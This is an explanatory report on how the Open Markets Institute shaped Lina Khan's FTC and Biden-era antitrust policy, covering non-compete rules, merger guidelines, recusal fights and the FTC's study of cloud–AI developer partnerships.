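# The Open Markets Institute's influence on Lina Khan's FTC and Biden-era AI antitrust

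## The Open Markets Institute and its people in government

The Open Markets Institute is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Barry Lynn, a journalist, started it in 2010 as a program inside New America, a larger think tank, and it became independent in 2017. Its second employee, Lina Khan, chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from June 2021 to January 2025. Two other alumni took posts in the Biden administration. The institute belongs to a wider anti-monopoly movement of advocates, scholars and officials who want antitrust law to limit private power itself. They are often called New Brandeisians, after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Members of the movement agree on a lot, so an official may do what the institute wants without being influenced by it. Showing influence requires a documented path from one of the institute's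 people, texts or requests to an official decision.

### The enforcers and their tools

Two federal agencies enforce antitrust law. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division can bring both civil and criminal cases, for instance against price-fixers in criminal court. The FTC is a commission of up to five members who decide by majority vote, and it also enforces consumer protection law.

Either agency can sue and ask a judge for a remedy, such as stopping a merger or forcing the sale of a business. The FTC can also try a case before its own administrative law judge, and the commissioners themselves hear any appeal. This mattered later, when companies tried to remove Khan from their cases.

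The FTC also has a milder tool, the 6(b) study, named after a section of the FTC Act. The commission orders companies to hand over information, and its staff write a report. The commission does not accuse anyone of breaking the law in a 6(b) study and cannot use one to make a company change its conduct, though what the staff learn may lead to a lawsuit.

Whether conduct violates antitrust law depends on what judges think the law is for. In the 1960s the government blocked a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains that would together have held 7.5 percent of the local market, as Mullins recounts in *Big Tech Is About to Spend a Ton of Money* (2019). In 1978 the law professor Robert Bork published *The Antitrust Paradox*, which argued that antitrust law should aim for economic efficiency and that mergers were generally dangerous only when they harmed "consumer welfare." Courts and both political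 parties adopted the idea. Under the consumer welfare standard, enforcers judge conduct by its effect on consumers, mainly through price, output and quality.

### The break with New America

Lynn became interested in monopoly through supply chains. He was editing a business magazine in 1999 when an earthquake in Taiwan cut off semiconductor exports and computer plants in Texas and California shut down. He wanted to know why the industry depended on so few places, and while writing two books he concluded that the cause was the decline of antitrust enforcement. His team at New America wrote journalism, much of it for the *Washington Monthly*, instead of the white papers other think tanks produced. According to Mullins, leading lawmakers would not take Lynn's calls, and he helped support himself by writing for an airline magazine.

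Google, its longtime executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's foundation had given New America nearly $20 million by 2017, according to *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018). Schmidt had also chaired New America's board until 2016. In June 2016, Lynn's program held a conference on monopoly with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was due to meet Google's top lobbyist and wanted to know why Google and Lynn's colleagues had not had more warning. In an email, she told Lynn to think about how he was imperiling funding for others. In his reply, which The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn wrote that he had told colleagues about the event and that alerting outside companies was not standard practice.

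A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favoring its own shopping service, and Lynn's program published a 150-word statement applauding the decision. The *New York Times* later reported that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter. The statement disappeared from New America's website and reappeared a few hours later, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, a summary of the *Times* story. On June 29, 2017, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave New America. She gave him two months to move the program and its eight full-time employees out quietly. He went to the *Times* instead, and New America dismissed him on August 30, the day the story ran.

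Lynn maintained that he lost his place because of Google's reaction to the statement. In a statement from New America (2017), Slaughter called that implication "absolutely false" and blamed his repeated refusal to meet its standards of openness and collegiality. She pointed out that Google had known Open Markets' views for years. In an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, she explained that the earlier statement had gone up before she finished reviewing it and that she had wanted to warn the funder first. The economist Brad DeLong, who posted the excerpts, could not follow her reasoning. He asked why, if the trouble was one employee's honesty, a group of promising young researchers had been sent away with him.

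New America's board then hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with the organization. According to Cohen, most of the staff Huggett spoke to trusted its intellectual independence, and Huggett found that people did not attribute Lynn's departure to funder pressure. Both the review, which the board commissioned, and Lynn's reading of a private conversation are limited evidence. The two accounts overlap more than either side admitted, since Slaughter's own words show that she wanted donors to hear bad news early and that Lynn's failure to arrange this counted against him. The published emails contain no request from Google that he leave.

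Open Markets relaunched the next day from a rented co-working space. The scandal probably helped the group, because it illustrated Lynn's thesis about corporate power better than another article could have. By 2019, his team had briefed the staffs of Warren, Bernie Sanders and other presidential candidates.

### Khan's case against the consumer welfare standard

By then Khan, a former member of Lynn's staff, had given the movement its best-known legal argument in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), which she wrote as a student at Yale Law School. The title plays on Bork's. In the acknowledgments, she thanked Lynn "for introducing me to these issues in the first place" and the law professor David Singh Grewal for encouraging her to pursue the project.

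Amazon took in $107 billion in 2015 and by some estimates captured 46 percent of online shopping, yet in its best year it had kept less than 1 percent of its sales as profit. Judged by its prices alone, it looked harmless, but Khan argued that current prices are a poor guide to future power. A company may charge low prices because competition forces it to, or because it is spending its investors' money to drive out rivals, and enforcers can't tell which from the prices at one moment. She argued that they should therefore study the structure of the market, including who depends on whom and whether losing money now makes strategic sense.

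Predatory pricing is selling below cost to drive out competitors and then charge more once they are gone. Congress began passing laws against it in 1914, with Standard Oil's price cuts in mind. Economists and lawyers of the Chicago School, to which Bork belonged, thought it rarely made sense because the losses are certain and any later price rise will attract new competitors. By the early 1990s the Supreme Court had adopted a "recoupment test," under which a plaintiff must show that the predator was likely to earn its losses back.

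Khan argued that platforms undermine this reasoning. A marketplace grows more useful as more buyers and sellers join it, so an early lead tends to last, and investors will pay for one. They valued Amazon at more than 900 times its earnings, which let it sustain losses that few ordinary retailers could have survived. Recoupment also becomes hard to detect, because a company with millions of products can make up its losses on one by charging more for another or by pressing its suppliers for better terms.

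Her second concern was vertical integration, the ownership of several stages of a supply chain. A dominant shoemaker that buys shoe shops has a reason to treat other shoemakers badly, and courts once stopped mergers on that ground. The Chicago School held that such combinations almost never hurt consumers. Khan saw the same conflict of interest at Amazon on a much larger scale. The company runs the marketplace where independent merchants sell and also competes with them there. It can see which of their products do well and bring out its own versions. Merchants can't easily leave, because close to half of all online buyers search for products on Amazon first.

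She offered two alternative remedies. One was to restore older antitrust principles. Below-cost pricing by a dominant platform would count as predatory unless the platform could justify it, and enforcers would police the platform's expansion into neighboring businesses more strictly. The other was to accept the platform's dominance and regulate it as a common carrier, like a railroad, with a duty to serve everyone on equal terms.

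Defenders of the consumer welfare standard disputed Khan's facts. She had used Amazon's price war with the owner of Diapers.com, which Amazon later bought, as an example of predation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reexamined the episode in *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* and concluded that Amazon's pricing was not predatory and had benefited consumers. It judged vertical integration good for both shoppers and sellers. On this view, competition is supposed to produce low prices, and a rule that treats them with suspicion makes people pay more today to prevent a harm that may never happen. A reviewer at Econlib, an economics website, admired Khan's survey of the case law but found a "glaring hole" in its treatment of predatory pricing. Her history draws on Ida Tarbell's exposé of Standard Oil, but the economist John McGee had argued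 in 1958, from the trial record, that the company mostly bought out its rivals.

Others objected to the movement as a whole. Joshua Wright, a conservative law professor, derided it as "Hipster Antitrust." Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, told Mullins that Lynn's approach would apply antitrust law to political problems it is not designed to solve, such as corporate influence over Congress.

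Some of this disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the consumer welfare standard can count worse quality and lost innovation as harms. Khan acknowledged that by some measures the FTC had alleged harm to innovation in about a third of its merger actions over a decade. She objected that such concerns rarely drive a case, especially outside mergers, because price is easier to measure. A defender of the standard could grant that and ask for better measurement, but this would not settle Lynn's larger claim that antitrust should protect democracy and the small proprietor from private power. Hovenkamp's objection to that claim is strong, because a judge has no common unit for weighing a company's political influence against its low prices. As chair, Khan did not always need to win that argument. She told The Williams Record, her college newspaper, that her agency's achievements often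 still fitted the traditional view of what antitrust is for.

### Alumni and allies

Sources differ on when Khan joined Lynn. She graduated from Williams College in 2010, and Lynn has described her as arriving fresh out of college, according to the Open Markets Institute's *'She's going to prevail'*. Her staff biography, New America's *Lina Khan*, lists her as a policy analyst from 2011 to 2014, and Facebook's lawyers, working from her résumé, also gave 2011, so that year has better support. She remained a fellow of the program during law school, which may explain the seven years the institute credits her with in *Open Markets Applauds President Biden's Choice to Nominate Lina Khan for Commissioner*.

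Khan returned to Open Markets as legal director in 2017. In July 2018 Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, hired her as a legal fellow. That fall she began an academic fellowship at Columbia Law School, though she still spoke for Open Markets at an FTC hearing in October. From March 2019 to October 2020 she was counsel to the House antitrust subcommittee, where she helped lead the investigation into digital markets, according to Columbia Law School's *Lina Khan*. The Senate confirmed her to the FTC by 69 votes to 28 on June 15, 2021, and she became chair the same day. She had left the institute nearly three years earlier, and the House investigation had given her a standing in Washington that did not depend on her former title there.

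Sarah Miller was the institute's deputy director in 2019. She had advised Treasury leaders under President Obama, and in 2020 she founded a separate advocacy group, the American Economic Liberties Project. She then served on Biden's transition team and later became Khan's senior adviser and chief of staff, according to the Center for Law and the Economy's *Sarah Miller*.

Beth Baltzan, a trade lawyer, was a senior fellow at Open Markets. Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, made her a senior adviser in April 2021. According to USTR's *Ambassador Katherine Tai appoints Elizabeth Baltzan as Senior Advisor* (2021), Baltzan had already worked in the trade office from 2003 to 2009 and had been Democratic trade counsel to the House Ways and Means Committee from 2012 to 2016. She therefore hardly needed the institute's help to get the job, but business critics treated her as a channel for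 its influence. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial page accused Khan and groups including Open Markets of manipulating Tai, and the US Chamber of Commerce posted Baltzan's emails online. *The American Prospect* defended her in *Corporate Attack Dogs Find a New Subject to Bully*, an article the institute reposted. Her fellowship links the institute to the trade office, but it does not show that the institute determined any of the office's decisions.

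Three other officials were allies of the institute but did not come to government from its staff. Tim Wu, who worked on President Biden's competition order in the White House, was a Columbia law professor who had written *The Curse of Bigness*, a history of the Brandeis tradition. Elizabeth Wilkins, who ran the FTC's policy planning office under Khan, had come from the White House. Jonathan Kanter, head of the Antitrust Division from 2021 to 2024, had spent most of his career in private practice, where his clients included Microsoft and Yelp, both critics of Google. His tie to Open Markets was their shared opposition to Google, which Lynn's group attacked as advocates and Kanter attacked on behalf of clients. Google later argued that this past work made him unfit to oversee its cases, according to MLex's *Big Tech push to get Khan, Kanter recused takes hit* (2022).

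### The recusal petitions

On June 30, 2021, Amazon asked the FTC to keep Khan out of antitrust matters concerning the company, citing her "long track record of detailed pronouncements" (MediaPost, *Amazon Seeks To Disqualify FTC Chair From Antitrust Probe*). Facebook made a similar request on July 14. Both relied on the rule that an official must step aside if a disinterested observer could conclude that she has already judged the facts and law of a particular case.

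Facebook's petition, which the company attached a year later to Meta's *Petition for Recusal* (2022), described Khan's time at Open Markets in detail. In November 2017 she signed a letter from the institute about Facebook's dominance, which urged the FTC to prohibit mergers between Facebook and potential competitors. In a March 2018 press release, the institute called on the agency to reverse its approval of the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases and to ban further acquisitions for at least five years. It also led a campaign, Freedom from Facebook, to get the FTC to break up the company. The petition cited Khan's academic articles, the House report and her Twitter posts as well.

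Khan had told senators at her confirmation hearing that she had no financial conflicts or personal ties that would require recusal, as the Office of Senator Warren (2021) pointed out in her defense. On August 19 the FTC filed an amended complaint against Facebook and announced that it had dismissed the petition, saying the company's rights would be protected because a federal judge would hear the case. The agency had first sued in December 2020, before Khan arrived, but the amended complaint depended on her vote. The commissioners approved it three to two, and if she had recused herself, the tie would have blocked it.

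Facebook then took its objection to court, where Judge James Boasberg rejected it in January 2022. He reasoned that a commissioner who votes to sue acts like a prosecutor, and that the law expects less neutrality from prosecutors than from judges. He also found that Facebook had pointed to Khan's views on antitrust law but had not alleged personal animosity.

That reasoning left open what would happen if she sat as a judge. The company, by then called Meta, petitioned for her recusal when the FTC reviewed its purchase of Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness apps. The FTC denied the petition without Khan's participation. In the *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*, the majority reasoned that her statements concerned social networking, a different market, and noted that her name was not on the March 2018 press release. Commissioner Christine Wilson dissented, arguing in an opinion published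 by the FTC that letting Khan act as adjudicator would violate due process and federal ethics standards.

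## How the institute's ideas became federal policy

On July 9, 2021, less than four weeks after Khan became chair, President Biden signed an executive order on competition that covered industries from meatpacking to hearing aids. Several passages matched positions Open Markets had argued for years. The evidence of the institute's influence is stronger for non-compete clauses in employment contracts, because the FTC listed a petition from the institute among the steps that led to its rule on them.

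### The competition order

In *Executive Order 14036* (2021), Biden blamed decades of consolidation, and the government's failure to act on it, for weakening competition. He made it federal policy to enforce antitrust law against concentrated industries. He also gave agencies 72 specific tasks, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *Takeaways From President Trump's Revocation of Biden-Era Executive Order on Competition*.

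The force of each instruction depended on who received it. A president can direct Cabinet departments, so Biden used "shall" in his instructions to their heads. The health secretary had 120 days to propose a rule on selling hearing aids over the counter, and the transportation secretary had 45 days to propose one requiring airlines to refund baggage fees when bags arrive very late. Congress had given the FTC and other independent agencies some distance from the White House, so Biden only "encouraged" them. The wording on non-competes was especially cautious, with the FTC chair "encouraged to consider working with the rest of the Commission" on a rule. A president might not need such care today. The Supreme Court has since weakened the FTC's independence and left it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

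The order also created a White House Competition Council, led by the president's chief economic adviser, to keep the agencies working on their assignments. Its members included the attorney general and seven Cabinet secretaries, and the adviser was to invite the heads of the FTC and four other regulators. The council received reports from departments but could not discuss current or planned enforcement actions, which kept it out of individual cases.

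Tim Wu was special assistant for technology and competition policy at the White House from March 2021 to January 2023. Press accounts generally credited him as the main architect of Biden's 2021 executive order on competition. The order lists "unfair competition in attention markets" among the problems with dominant internet platforms. That phrase looks like Wu's own, as he had written a history of the advertising business called *The Attention Merchants*. He shared the institute's outlook but could also draw on his own work.

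In the order, Biden expressed concern about "serial mergers" and "the acquisition of nascent competitors" in technology, and he reaffirmed that the government could challenge mergers completed long ago. Open Markets had gone much further in its campaign against Facebook, calling for outright bans and the reversal of past approvals. Biden agreed with the institute about the problem, but his order did not impose any bans or name any company.

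On repair, Biden encouraged the FTC to consider rules against manufacturers that stop farmers from fixing their own equipment, and he ordered the Defense Department to plan how to avoid contracts that stop service members from fixing theirs. The institute favored repair rights, but so did farm groups and independent repair shops. The FTC had also criticized manufacturers' repair restrictions in a May 2021 report to Congress. Nothing in the order's text indicates that the institute was the source.

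### The ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops a worker from joining or starting a competitor for a set time after leaving a job. The sandwich chain Jimmy John's barred departing workers for two years from any business that was within three miles of one of its shops and made more than a tenth of its revenue from sandwiches. Non-competes bound about 30 million Americans, or one worker in five, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Non-Compete Clause Rule* (2024).

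On March 20, 2019, Open Markets, 19 other organizations and 46 individuals asked the FTC to ban non-compete clauses for workers. The institute led the effort, according to Bloomberg's *Labor Groups Petition U.S. FTC to Ban Non-Compete Clauses*. The Open Markets Institute's *Petition for Rulemaking to Prohibit Worker Non-Compete Clauses* argued that the FTC could declare every worker non-compete illegal without having to prove harm one employer at a time. It relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition," a phrase the Supreme Court had read as going beyond the other antitrust laws. It also relied on a 1973 appeals court decision that allowed the FTC to write binding rules on such methods.

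The petitioners also argued that it was not enough for courts to refuse to enforce noncompete clauses. California's courts already refused, yet nearly one in five workers there had signed one, and workers who do not know that the clause is unenforceable may stay in their jobs because of it.

The FTC held a workshop on non-competes on January 9, 2020, while Republicans controlled the commission. ArentFox Schiff's *The Future of Employment Non-Competes* credits the petition with prompting it. The FTC was more guarded in its later proposed *Non-Compete Clause Rule*, which dated the agency's interest to the mid-2010s, listed the petition, and attributed the agency's growing attention to mounting evidence. By the time of the workshop, nineteen state attorneys general and ten senators, one of them a Republican, also wanted a rule. McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Considers Taking on Non-Competes in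 the Workplace Through Rulemaking* reported that both Democratic commissioners strongly supported one.

The Open Markets Institute's *Letter to President-elect Biden re FTC Action on Noncompete Clauses* (2020) asked Biden to appoint commissioners who would ban the clauses and to endorse the use of the FTC's rulemaking power. Seven months later, his executive order endorsed using that power, but only to "curtail the unfair use" of non-competes. The institute could hardly claim to have changed his mind about non-competes, since its letter noted that he had consistently opposed them.

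Under Khan, the FTC announced its proposed rule on January 5, 2023, and it closely resembled the petition's design. It relied on Section 5, covered workers at every income level, and treated independent contractors as workers. It would have made it illegal to use a non-compete even where no court would enforce it. It also exempted most non-competes tied to the sale of a business, a subject the petitioners had set aside. Three of the FTC's examples, Jimmy John's, Amazon and the payday lender Check Into Cash, had appeared in the petition, but all three were already public, so the overlap is weak evidence of the petition's influence.

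The petitioners had dismissed employers' main defense of non-competes, that the clauses protect money spent on training and trade secrets, but the FTC called lost investment the rule's greatest likely cost. It cited one study's estimate that ending enforcement would cut the number of workers receiving training by 14.7 percent in occupations that use the clauses heavily, and another study in which knowledge-intensive companies spent 32 percent less on equipment after enforcement weakened. It still judged the benefits larger, citing lower wages where the clauses are enforceable and a study in which the value of companies' patents, relative to their assets, rose by about 31 percent when enforcement weakened.

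More than 26,000 people and groups sent comments, and over 25,000 of the comments supported a ban. On April 23, 2024, the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to approve the final rule (JD Supra, *OFCCP Week in Review*, 2024). The rule, due to take effect on September 4, would ban new non-competes for everyone but leave senior executives bound by the ones they had already signed. The institute had wanted the ban to cover those existing agreements too.

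The petition probably influenced the rule's content more than the decision to issue it. Biden and the Democratic commissioners already opposed non-competes, and a milder rule, limited to low-paid workers, was an obvious alternative. The institute pressed for a flat ban under Section 5 and got most of what it wanted. Khan had also made the legal case herself, in a 2020 article with Rohit Chopra arguing that the FTC should write competition rules. The institute cited the article in its letter to Biden.

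The rule failed in court on that legal theory. Section 6(g) of the FTC Act lets the commission "make rules and regulations" to carry out the act. Khan argued in *Statement of Chair Khan* that the statute's text, its history and the case law all gave the agency authority for the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Trade Commission's Non-Compete Rule* (2024) called the question unsettled. On August 15, 2024, a federal court in Florida blocked enforcement against a company that had sued. Five days later, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down nationwide, holding that Section 6(g) did not authorize substantive competition rules and that the FTC had not justified so broad a ban.

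Khan's FTC appealed, but her successor as chair, the Republican Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the rule. The FTC announced that its commissioners voted three to one on September 5, 2025, to drop the appeals. Three days later, the appeals court closed the Texas case. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule would have wiped out 30 million contracts and displaced laws in 46 states without helping a single worker. He agreed that non-competes can be abusive and promised to attack them case by case. The day before the vote, the FTC had acted against a pet cremation company, Gateway Pet Memorial Services, over its non-competes.

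### The 2023 Merger Guidelines

The FTC and the Antitrust Division publish merger guidelines to explain to companies how they decide which deals to challenge. The guidelines do not bind judges, though judges often consult them. Biden's order encouraged both agencies to consider revising the guidelines, and they published a draft in July 2023 and a final version that December.

The most concrete change was to the agencies' criteria for presuming that a merger is harmful. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. A market of six companies with shares of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10 percent scores 1,850, and a merger of the two smallest would raise the score by 200 to 2,050. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed harm only if a merger left the score above 2,500 and raised it by more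 than 200, so they would not have presumed this merger harmful. The 2023 guidelines lowered those thresholds to 1,800 and 100, which this merger would exceed. They also added a presumption against a merger that gives one company more than 30 percent of a market and raises the score by more than 100.

Companies can still rebut the presumption by showing that the deal is unlikely to do harm. The agencies had already used the lower figures, 1,800 and 100, from 1982 until 2010. Werden, in *Two Bridges Too Far*, found the draft "radically different" in form from earlier guidelines but thought its first eight principles could all be read as variations on the earlier guidelines' theme. Reason's *Meet the New FTC* argued instead that the agencies had abandoned the consumer welfare standard for an outdated reliance on market shares.

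Open Markets preferred outright bans, like the one it had sought on Facebook's acquisitions. The guidelines took up concerns from Khan's article and the institute's campaigns, such as purchases of potential rivals, strings of small acquisitions and the power of platforms, but they left each deal to be argued on its evidence. Although the institute and the agencies shared these concerns, none of the new presumptions can be clearly traced to a specific request from the institute.

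In February 2025 Ferguson kept the merger guidelines, as did the Antitrust Division's acting head, Omeed Assefi. Ferguson wanted stability between administrations and rejected calls to write new guidelines or bring back the 2010 version, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. The law firm found the decision somewhat surprising because only Democratic commissioners had voted on the guidelines. In January 2026 an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI mergers, as Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*.

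### Other routes to the same policies

Much of this program had backers more powerful than a think tank. The House antitrust subcommittee spent 16 months investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. In October 2020 its Democratic staff recommended separating dominant platforms from the businesses that compete on them and presuming the platforms' acquisitions illegal. The investigation was only partly independent of the institute's influence, because Khan helped lead it. But the subcommittee had internal company documents and sworn testimony from four chief executives, which Open Markets could not have obtained.

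Senator Warren is another mixed case. She spoke at Lynn's conference in 2016, and her presidential campaign's 2019 plan would have barred the largest platforms from selling on their own marketplaces, a restriction similar to one Khan's article had suggested. But Warren had gained her national following and her network of officials without Lynn's help. That network included Chopra, who had helped her set up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and who backed a non-compete rule before Khan reached the FTC.

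The lawsuits of late 2020 are better evidence that enforcement was changing anyway. Trump's Justice Department sued Google that October. The FTC sued Facebook in December, after its Republican chairman, Joseph Simons, voted with the two Democratic commissioners. Both agencies made conventional monopolization claims that supporters of the consumer welfare standard could accept. Open Markets had campaigned for a case against Facebook, but more than 40 state attorneys general also sued the company on the same day as the FTC. Tougher enforcement against large technology companies would probably have come without the institute, though a federal ban on nearly all non-competes is harder to imagine without it.

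### Khan's record and her critics

Khan lost some prominent cases. In 2023 judges refused to stop Meta's purchase of Within and Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the game maker Activision Blizzard. Her rules fared worse in court. Besides the non-compete ban, Ferguson pointed to two that appeals courts threw out in 2025, one on car dealers and one on subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In both, the judges found that the FTC had skipped a required procedural step, so those losses are hard to blame on a hostile reading of antitrust law.

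Ferguson also counted only four non-compete cases in four years, three of which the FTC settled the day before it proposed the rule. He complained that staff had spent thousands of hours on a doomed regulation when they could have been suing employers. The criticism is fair, since his own FTC brought such a case without the rule.

FTC staff were unhappy too. When Commissioner Christine Wilson announced her resignation in February 2023, she cited surveys in which the share of FTC employees who agreed that senior officials maintained high standards of honesty and integrity had fallen from 87 percent in 2020 to 49 percent. She also renewed her objection to Khan's role in the Within case. Merger lawyers objected when the agencies under Biden stopped giving harmless deals early clearance and became reluctant to settle merger cases. In its *Statement on Revocation of Biden-Harris Executive Order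 on Competition* (2025), the Department of Justice said it had restored both early clearance and settlements.

Khan replied that a perfect court record was the wrong measure of success, since an agency can get one by bringing only easy cases. Her defenders could also point to late 2024, when judges blocked Kroger's $25 billion purchase of the supermarket chain Albertsons and an $8.5 billion merger of the handbag makers Tapestry and Capri. In the Within case, the judge ruled against the FTC on the facts but accepted that buying a potential competitor can be illegal. Supporters saw some discontent as an unavoidable result of changing an agency that had let Facebook buy Instagram. That may explain part of the fall in the survey, but answers to a question about honesty reflect more than a dislike of change.

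### The revocation of the order

President Trump revoked the competition order on August 13, 2025. According to Foley & Lardner, Ferguson said the order had encouraged "top-down competition regulations" and had given the Biden administration a flawed basis for its "undue hostility toward mergers and acquisitions." Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, said her approach meant empowering Americans in free markets, "not enabling regulators and bureaucrats to prescribe outcomes."

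Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14337*, revoked Biden's order in a single sentence, which ended the council's mandate and the instructions to agencies but left the agencies' legal powers alone. In *A Setback for Digital Fairness*, Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had praised Biden's order, regretted the loss of a framework that let agencies act together. Existing regulations, including the one that allows over-the-counter sales of hearing aids, stayed in force because an agency must complete a separate rulemaking to repeal them. The Merger Guidelines also survived. A more demanding form that companies had to file before large mergers, announced in October 2024, remained in place until a federal judge in Texas struck it down. By March 2026, Trump's FTC and Justice Department were asking for public comment on how to replace the older form, which they called "insufficient," according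 to Koenig (2026), in *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*.

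## The AI inquiries under Khan and Kanter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, seventeen months after Khan became chair. Over the next two years, the FTC and the Antitrust Division opened inquiries into the chipmaker Nvidia, leading AI developers and those developers' investors. The most substantial result was a public report on three partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Neither agency brought an antitrust case against an AI developer under Khan and Kanter. Open Markets had asked for much more, and there is little evidence that its requests caused the inquiries.

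### How a few companies could control AI

To build and sell a large AI model, a company needs specialized chips, data centers, training data and a way to reach customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are the three largest cloud providers. They also design chips, hold large stores of data, develop their own models and can put AI into products people already use, such as Office or Google Search.

In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson analyzed the danger using two antitrust concepts. Input foreclosure means withholding something competitors need or charging them more for it, as a cloud provider could do by favoring its own AI partner when chips are scarce. Customer foreclosure means cutting off their access to buyers, as the owner of an operating system could do by steering users to its own assistant.

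Withholding an input costs money, however. Suppose a cloud provider could earn $100 million in profit by renting chips to a startup, and it owns 30 percent of a competing AI developer. If it turns the startup away, the developer's value must rise by more than $333 million for the provider to profit from the refusal. If the startup rents from someone else, the provider loses the sale and gains nothing. Foreclosure is therefore most plausible when few other suppliers have spare capacity and the provider has a large stake in a competing product.

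A cloud provider that sells other companies' AI models alongside its own has the same conflict of interest that Khan saw in Amazon's marketplace. In a May 2023 *New York Times* article, Khan warned that dominant firms could use their control of cloud computing and data to "exclude or discriminate against downstream rivals."

### What Open Markets asked for

In November 2023, the Open Markets Institute set out its own program in *AI in the Public Interest*. Barry Lynn and two colleagues argued there that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already positioned to control AI. They wanted governments to ban discrimination by dominant platforms, enforce copyright aggressively against them and treat the data they collect through essential services as public. They also wanted cloud computing separated from the largest platforms and regulated as a utility. They called on enforcers to reverse the platforms'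 AI mergers, investments and partnerships and to block similar deals.

The institute held a conference in Washington on the day it published the report. FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya took part in a keynote discussion, according to Tech Policy Press, and a *Financial Times* columnist interviewed Kanter's principal deputy, Doha Mekki, on stage, according to the institute. In December the institute and ten other groups cited the report in a letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), that urged the White House to do more against anti-competitive behavior in AI.

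The FTC announced its study of AI partnerships on January 25, 2024, ten weeks after the conference. In the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*, Lynn said the decision showed that regulators were "paying attention to our warnings" and those of other groups.

The timing fits his claim, but the FTC had begun related work earlier. It asked for public comments on cloud computing in March 2023 and held a panel on it in May, and its staff published an article on competition in generative AI in June. When the FTC described the study's origins, it cited those efforts and press coverage of the deals but did not mention the institute. The conference is evidence that the institute had access to officials, but it does not show that the institute's report led to the study.

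The agencies also stopped far short of the Open Markets Institute's program. The FTC examined the partnerships but did not try to undo them, and neither agency tried to turn cloud computing into a utility. The FTC does not enforce copyright, but it had sent comments on the subject to the Copyright Office two weeks before the institute's report came out. In a later report, the institute asked regulators to "nullify restrictive partnerships" and break up dominant gatekeepers.

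### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for their contracts, their reasons for the deals, any rights to influence a partner's decisions, and internal analyses of the effects on competition. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office.

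The partnerships were the largest of their kind. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this was already public. The new material came from internal documents, but FTC staff removed names and figures to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company wrote what.

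In return for their investments, the cloud providers received equity or a share of profits, and some also received a share of revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly held nonvoting shares in Anthropic. At least some of the companies had considered the possibility of a cloud provider one day buying its partner outright, and others were less receptive to the idea.

Contract terms could also give cloud providers influence over developers. At least one deal let a cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer. Another effectively prevented the developer from releasing a model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers. This restriction protects the cloud provider's investment, but it also removes one way for the developer to win customers directly.

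The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending." Anthropic reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon's first round of investment. Amazon still had to supply the computing, but the arrangement reduced its risk and secured a large customer. One cloud provider had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions, but the internal documents suggested that several companies saw them as linked. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnerships.

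Some developers received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones, along with engineering help and access to the cloud providers' business customers. The staff could not tell whether the discounts were unusual because they had not collected the prices that other large customers negotiated privately.

The staff were most concerned about three possible effects:

- **Access to computing and talent.** In 2023, one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Another document complained that a few large customers were using scarce chips disproportionately and that steep discounts encouraged hoarding. The staff did not know whether the shortage had continued. They also pointed to deals in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon had hired the leaders of the AI startups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept.
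- **The cost of switching.** Spending commitments and exclusivity terms can tie a developer to one cloud, and so can technology. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that has adapted its software to those chips must rewrite part of it to leave.
- **Sensitive information.** One cloud provider saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on a partner's output. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure."

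The report's strongest evidence is the documents on information, because they record what the companies received and how they planned to use it. The evidence on computing is weaker because demand for chips exceeded supply everywhere, and a cloud provider with too few chips would have turned startups away even if it had no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

The staff had no information from rival cloud providers or from developers outside the partnerships, and they wrote that judging the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Public accounts sometimes overstated the findings. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) reported that the deals raised the risk that the cloud providers would fully acquire the developers. The staff had written only that the partnerships left that possibility open.

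### Microsoft and OpenAI as an example

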